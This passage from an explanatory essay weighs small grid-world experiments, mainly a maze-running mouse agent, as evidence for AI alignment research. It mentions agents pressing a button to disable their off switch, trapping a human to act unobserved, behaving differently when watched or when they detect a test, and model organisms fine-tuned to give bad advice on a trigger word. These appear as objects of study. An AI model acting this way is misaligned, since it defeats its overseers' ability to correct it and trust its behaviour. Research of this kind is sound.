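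Language models also produce much longer episodes. A 5,000-token answer takes about 8.5 trillion multiplications and a ten-move trip to the cheese takes 17 million, so one answer takes as much computation as half a million trips. An entire maze training run of 5 billion moves takes about as much as a thousand such answers, which a language model can easily write in the first few updates of its training.

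The difference in time and money is smaller than these ratios, because graphics processors handle a few large multiplications more efficiently than many small ones. The count also leaves out weight updates, which add a similar proportion to both. Even so, a group that can afford one careful reinforcement learning run on a language model could train hundreds of maze agents.

### What many seeds buy

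Small agents take little compute to train, and the most valuable way to use this advantage is to repeat runs, since a single run can't show how common its result is. Suppose that one run in ten produces some odd behaviour. The table gives the chance that a researcher sees it at least once in a given number of runs. The last column gives the highest true rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, if no run shows the behaviour.

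| Number of seeds | Chance of seeing a one-in-ten behaviour | Highest plausible rate if no run shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 3 | 27% | 63% |
| 8 | 57% | 31% |
| 46 | 99% | 6% |
| 512 | almost 100% | 0.6% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used eight seeds in Cheese in the Corner. Even if all eight agents avoid the empty corner, up to three in ten agents trained the same way might still run to it. Timaeus trained 46 agents at each of two settings, which is enough to rule out all but fairly rare exceptions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, the only set here large enough to find a behaviour that occurs in one agent in several hundred.

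Training more seeds also gives a more precise estimate of how often a behavior occurs. At an alpha of 0.7 and a discount factor of 0.98, some of Elliott and colleagues' agents skipped the collecting stage and others didn't. If the true share that skip it is one half, an estimate from 15 seeds has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so a result anywhere between a quarter and three quarters would be unsurprising. With 46 seeds, the standard error is 7 points.

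Comparisons between two methods need repetition even more. With three runs of each, the clearest possible result is that every run of one method beats every run of the other. There are ten ways to split six runs into two groups of three, so chance would produce this result one time in ten. With five runs of each, it would do so one time in 126. A team that can run a large model only three times has to rely on other evidence, such as a very large effect or a good explanation.

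Even a large number of seeds measures only the variation within one setup. In Cheese on a Dish, the share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed depended on how many input grids showed the dish. Running a thousand seeds with six dish grids would give a very precise threshold for six grids but would not show what the threshold is for one grid. To learn how far a result holds, it is often better to run ten setups with ten seeds each than one setup with a hundred seeds.

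### Are small grids too simple to be informative?

A common complaint among alignment researchers is that simple grids rarely produce surprising results. If an agent gets more reward by pressing a button that disables its off switch, a competent learner will press the button, and anyone can work this out from a drawing of the grid without training an agent. DeepMind partly agreed when it announced the best-known grids, built by Leike and colleagues (DeepMind, 2017). It called the agents' failures "unsurprising", since nobody had designed those agents to solve the problems. But it described building such environments as a necessary step, because the failures might help researchers design agents that don't fail.

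The complaint is fair for demonstrations of an incentive, but much weaker for questions about what a network learns. Several results of training on small grids were hard to foresee even though the rules of the world were obvious. Few people would have guessed that a mouse could still ignore the cheese when one training level in a hundred placed it at random, or that an agent's apparent preference for yellow came from the way computers store colours. Leike and colleagues' Rainbow agent left the off switch alone because of which move the program recorded, and nobody could have predicted that from a drawing of the grid. Elliott and colleagues expected a larger alpha to push agents out of the drifting stage, but in their own fit, agents with a larger alpha drifted for longer.

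Another objection is that a grid can contain an alignment problem but not its solution. A real solution may need detailed feedback from people, or an agent that understands what people want, and neither fits into a 13 by 13 grid. How much this matters depends on the solution. Thornley and colleagues' reward for neutrality about shutdown needs only a record of earlier episode lengths, so a grid with three coins was a reasonable first test. A method that relies on a model's understanding of written instructions would fail in the maze even if the method were sound, because the small agent can't understand instructions.

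A grid can also flatter a solution. The regret-based methods worked best when the program knew the highest possible return in each level, and on a small grid a program can find it. Even there the work grows quickly. For Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had their program go through every order in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests. With three keys and ten chests there are

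$$3!\times\frac{10!}{7!}\times 5=21{,}600$$

such orders, where the 5 counts the ways to interleave keys and chests so that the mouse always has a key when it needs one. With ten keys and ten chests, the same method would have to check about $2\times10^{17}$ orders. Results that depend on an exact solver therefore describe what the method could do with information that nobody has outside small worlds.

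The essay *AI Risk Demos*, on Gwern's website, raises a different worry, that people may draw a false lesson from watching such an agent. In its example, an agent on a grid can trap a human in a far corner and then act without interference. A DQN agent, which learns by trial and error how good each move is in each situation, would have to try this strategy many times before settling on it. A viewer might conclude that any AI would have to practise bad behaviour openly, so someone would always notice and shut it down in time. This is a good reason to be careful with demonstrations, but the false lesson comes more from the learning algorithm than from the grid. A planning program that knows the grid's rules could calculate the strategy and use it on the first attempt.

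#### The case against adding complexity

Researchers who defend small worlds answer that realism makes failures harder to interpret. When an agent fails in a complicated environment, it may have the wrong goal, or it may not have seen or understood something. Langosco and colleagues' test of colour against shape had this problem, because shrinking the picture often made one of the two objects disappear. In the corner maze, the cheese has its own input grid and the walls can be removed, so when the mouse runs past the cheese, there are few explanations other than a wrong goal. Complex simulations are also too expensive for some people.

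Defenders add that machine learning researchers undervalue toy models in general. An experiment on a large model can confirm that a method works without showing why, because many other things could have caused the improvement. With a toy model, researchers can isolate the supposed cause first and then look for it at scale. Critics reply that working on systems close to the real ones builds skills and tools that toy models don't, and that a lasting solution may depend on details of how large models behave. Both arguments are reasonable, and they favor doing the two kinds of work in sequence over choosing between them.

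Researchers can also make the problem richer while keeping the world small. In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024) propose benchmarks built on themes they consider neglected in safety research, such as goals with an upper limit, several goals that the agent has to balance, and resources it has to share with other agents. If an agent needs some food but is harmed by too much, researchers can test whether it stops in time, which they can't do with a single piece of cheese. Making the objectives harder seems a better use of added complexity than larger mazes or more detailed graphics, because the cause of a failure stays fairly easy to trace.

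### When does a finding carry over?

Nobody will deploy a maze agent, so its weights are of no use outside the maze. A training method might carry over to a larger model, as might an explanation of why training went wrong. Whether they do depends on how much the researcher claims. A modest claim is that a failure can happen. A stronger one is that the same cause operates in other systems, and a much stronger one is that the failure is equally common there or stops at the same threshold. The corner-seeking mouse supports these claims to very different degrees.

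#### That the failure is possible

One clear example is enough to show that training with a correct reward can produce a competent agent with the wrong goal. The theorem that Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved is more general. It doesn't depend on the size or kind of network or on the training algorithm, so it holds for a model with a trillion weights as well as for one with 200,000.

Model size can still matter indirectly, because a larger model may get closer to the best return, and the theorem then covers only smaller values of alpha. For example, the theorem applies at an alpha of 1% if training ends within 0.01 of the best return, but only up to 0.01% if it ends within 0.0001. Better training narrows the range of alpha in which the failure is certain to be permitted, but only perfect training eliminates it.

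Shah and colleagues found a mild example in Gopher, a large language model. Their prompt contained sample conversations in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Given a new expression with no unknowns, Gopher still output a needless question, such as what 6 was, before the answer. It could do the arithmetic, but it had apparently learned to ask a question first along with the intended task. Because it learned this from a prompt and not from rewards, the example shows that such confusions occur in language models, but not that reinforcement learning causes them.

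#### That the cause is general

The proposed cause is that two goals call for the same behaviour in almost all of training, and the network learns whichever is easier. The evidence for this in small environments is good. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt Langosco and colleagues' maze with a different maze generator, a fixed size and plain grids instead of colour images. The mouse still learned to go to the corner. When they made the dish easier to detect by repeating it in the input, agents pursued the dish more often.

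The evidence from language models is more mixed. Elliott and colleagues cite two studies of reward models, one by Shen and colleagues (2023) on a bias toward longer answers and one by Zhang and colleagues (2025) on a bias toward formats such as lists. Both fit the pattern, since length and layout are easy to detect and often go together with quality. But the people who rated the answers may have preferred long ones, in which case the reward model learned their preference correctly and the fault was in the ratings. This doubt can't arise on a grid, because anyone can read the line of code that gives the reward.

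"Easier" may also mean something different for a language model pretrained on a large part of the internet. The maze agents start from random weights, so which goals are easy to learn depends on the input and the network's design. A pretrained model already has concepts for what people usually want. In some cases this could make the intended goal easier to learn. In others it could make it easy to learn a wrong goal that a randomly initialized network would never find, such as giving the answer the reader seems to hope for. It may well be that the general rule carries over to language models but the maze results don't help predict which goal they will learn.

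The research on learning stages is unusual because most of it went in the opposite direction. Elliott and colleagues took a theory that others had already tested on networks trained without rewards, and asked whether it also held for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues (2023) had found sudden transitions with a rising LLC in small autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input. Hoogland and colleagues (2025) and Carroll and colleagues (2025) had found them in transformers, the type of network behind language models, some trained on ordinary text and others on made-up regression problems. For reinforcement learning on a larger scale, Elliott and colleagues point to work by McGrath and colleagues (2022) on the stages in which the game-playing program AlphaZero acquired its knowledge of chess.

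This supports a general mechanism better than any number of additional mazes would, since these systems have little in common except that they are neural networks. However, it supports only part of the explanation. Stages in which complexity rises and error falls seem to be common, but for the collecting stage, the values measured in the maze didn't support the stronger claim that a simple wrong policy persists because the balance of simplicity and performance favours it. Elliott and colleagues think their methods should also work for reinforcement learning on large language models, but they list this as future work.

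Thornley and colleagues' shutdown method has been tested in the usual order, first on a table of probabilities, then on neural networks in a grid world, and then on language models. The effect persisted, but the networks chose between episode lengths far less evenly than the tables had. An attempt to find and change an agent's goals, as Mini and colleagues had done in a maze network, worked less well in the richer game Craftax. Success on a grid is therefore a reason to try a method on something larger, but a poor guide to how well it will work there.

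#### That the rate or threshold is the same

In the corner maze, domain randomization succeeded once roughly 10% of levels were distinguishing levels. This threshold is the result least likely to carry over to other settings. It was about ten times lower in Cheese on a Dish, with the same maze size, network and algorithm, so there is no reason to expect it to hold for a language model.

It would be hard even to define alpha for a language model. In the maze, a program places the cheese and can count the levels that distinguish the two goals. With a collection of conversations, someone would first have to know the proxy goal and then judge whether it conflicted with the intended goal in each conversation.

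At an alpha of 1%, a 200-million-step run contains about 15,600 levels from the random generator, if every parallel copy of the maze gets a new level in each cycle. Most agents still ran to the corner, even though they had trained on thousands of mazes where doing so earned nothing. Developers therefore can't assume that adding a few thousand corrective examples to a large training set will be enough, because it wasn't enough even in this very simple world. That lesson may be more robust than the exact value of the threshold.

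Researchers could also use small agents to test whether the threshold depends on model size. Abdel Sadek and colleagues and Elliott and colleagues used the same basic network, so their results can't show how the threshold changes with size. Testing five network sizes with five values of alpha and eight seeds would take 200 runs, or about 130 GPU hours if every network ran as fast as the original, though the larger ones would take longer. If the threshold fell steadily as networks grew, researchers could extrapolate the trend, although going from millions of weights to billions would still be risky. If the threshold varied erratically with size, that would be a good reason to stop quoting the 10% figure.

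#### Whether the remedy carries over

The guarantee for minimax regret has no term for model size either, but it does assume that the agent sees the whole level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a version for agents that see only part of it. Such an agent sometimes has to guess, so even the best policy has some regret that it can't avoid. If training comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, the agent's loss in deployment is at most

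$$\varepsilon + (\text{unavoidable regret in the worst mixture of levels}) - (\text{unavoidable regret in deployment})$$

Suppose the cheese is hidden in some training mazes, and even the best policy has a regret of 0.3 there. In deployment, the cheese is always visible and a perfect score is possible. A mouse that runs to the empty corner 30% of the time in each of these easy mazes can still count as optimal, because its worst regret is no higher than the 0.3 that no policy can avoid. Language models are nearly always in this position, since a request seldom contains everything the user wants. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention a refinement that could address the problem by having the agent keep improving on the easier levels after it reaches the limit on the hard ones.

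Abdel Sadek and colleagues are optimistic about scale for another reason. Finding situations in which an agent does badly is a skill, so more capable systems should make better adversaries. This is plausible, but their experiments can't support it, because the adversaries were programs that stored, replayed and randomly edited mazes, not learned models that could become more capable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also repeat a warning from Ngo and colleagues (2024) that training could make matters worse if it makes an agent's abilities more robust without correcting its goal, since the agent would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

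### What the mouse doesn't have

Some failures need abilities that a maze agent lacks, and for those a grid has little to offer.

The most obvious ability a small agent lacks is language. Nobody can tell the mouse that the cheese matters and the corner doesn't, but a language model's user can write this in the prompt. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention work by Starace (2023) that gives agents a written description of the task to steer them toward the intended goal. Language also allows failures that have no counterpart in a network whose only outputs are four probabilities. A language model can misread an instruction, follow its wording against its purpose, or give a false account of what it did.

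All of the mouse's behavior also comes from a single training process, which researchers can repeat from the beginning with one setting changed. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, and reinforcement learning then modifies what it has learned. If the model behaves badly afterwards, the cause may be the text, the rewards or the way the two interact, and few groups can afford to repeat the first stage to find out.

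Finally, the mouse can't detect that it is being tested. Its input shows only walls, a mouse and cheese, so only the layout can distinguish a test from ordinary training. On an open grid, researchers can check all 14,520 states, leaving no untested situation in which the agent could behave differently. A language model may detect from the style of a prompt that it is probably being tested, which makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

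Leike and colleagues' grid with a supervisor comes closest to this problem, because agents there behaved differently when watched. But those agents could observe the supervisor directly, and they learned by trial and error that its presence affected their reward. A model that infers from indirect clues whether anyone is watching is more worrying. A researcher could add an input to the maze that is switched on only during tests, and see how quickly an agent learns to use it, but this would measure how agents exploit a signal they are given, not whether they can infer that they are being watched.

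### Small language models with a known fault

One way to keep some of the control that a grid offers without giving up language and pretraining is to put a large model in a small world. Two papers from 2026 present Leike and colleagues' grids to language models as text. The hidden safety score remains exact, and the agent keeps what it learned in pretraining. That may include descriptions of these grids, which have been public since 2017, so a good score could partly result from the model recognizing them.

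Another way is to train a small language model to have a particular fault. Researchers call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. They might fine-tune a pretrained model on examples in which it gives bad advice whenever a certain word appears in the prompt, and fine-tune a second copy on similar examples without the fault. Then they can give both copies to colleagues who don't know which is which, and see whether a proposed detection method identifies the faulty one. The researchers can check the result because they know which copy has the fault, just as they can with an agent known to run to the corner.

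The main criticism is that such a model may be unrealistic. Its makers taught it the fault directly, in a short final stage of training, so the fault may be easier to find or remove than one that develops gradually because it earns reward. A method that detects the planted fault could miss one that developed naturally, and a method that removes it may only have undone recent, shallow fine-tuning. The model's makers also chose how often it misbehaves, so that rate can't be used to estimate how often other models will.

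Grid experiments are open to a milder version of the same objection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish in six input grids to encourage agents to rely on it and produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization. But they left the agent to learn the wrong goal by itself from a correct reward, and they could vary the number of dish grids to see how much their choice mattered. Similarly, makers of model organisms can train a model on a task where the intended and unintended goals nearly always lead to the same behavior, instead of showing it examples of the fault, and measure how often it learns the wrong goal. This takes more runs and may not produce the fault, but a fault that appears this way is much better evidence about ordinary training.
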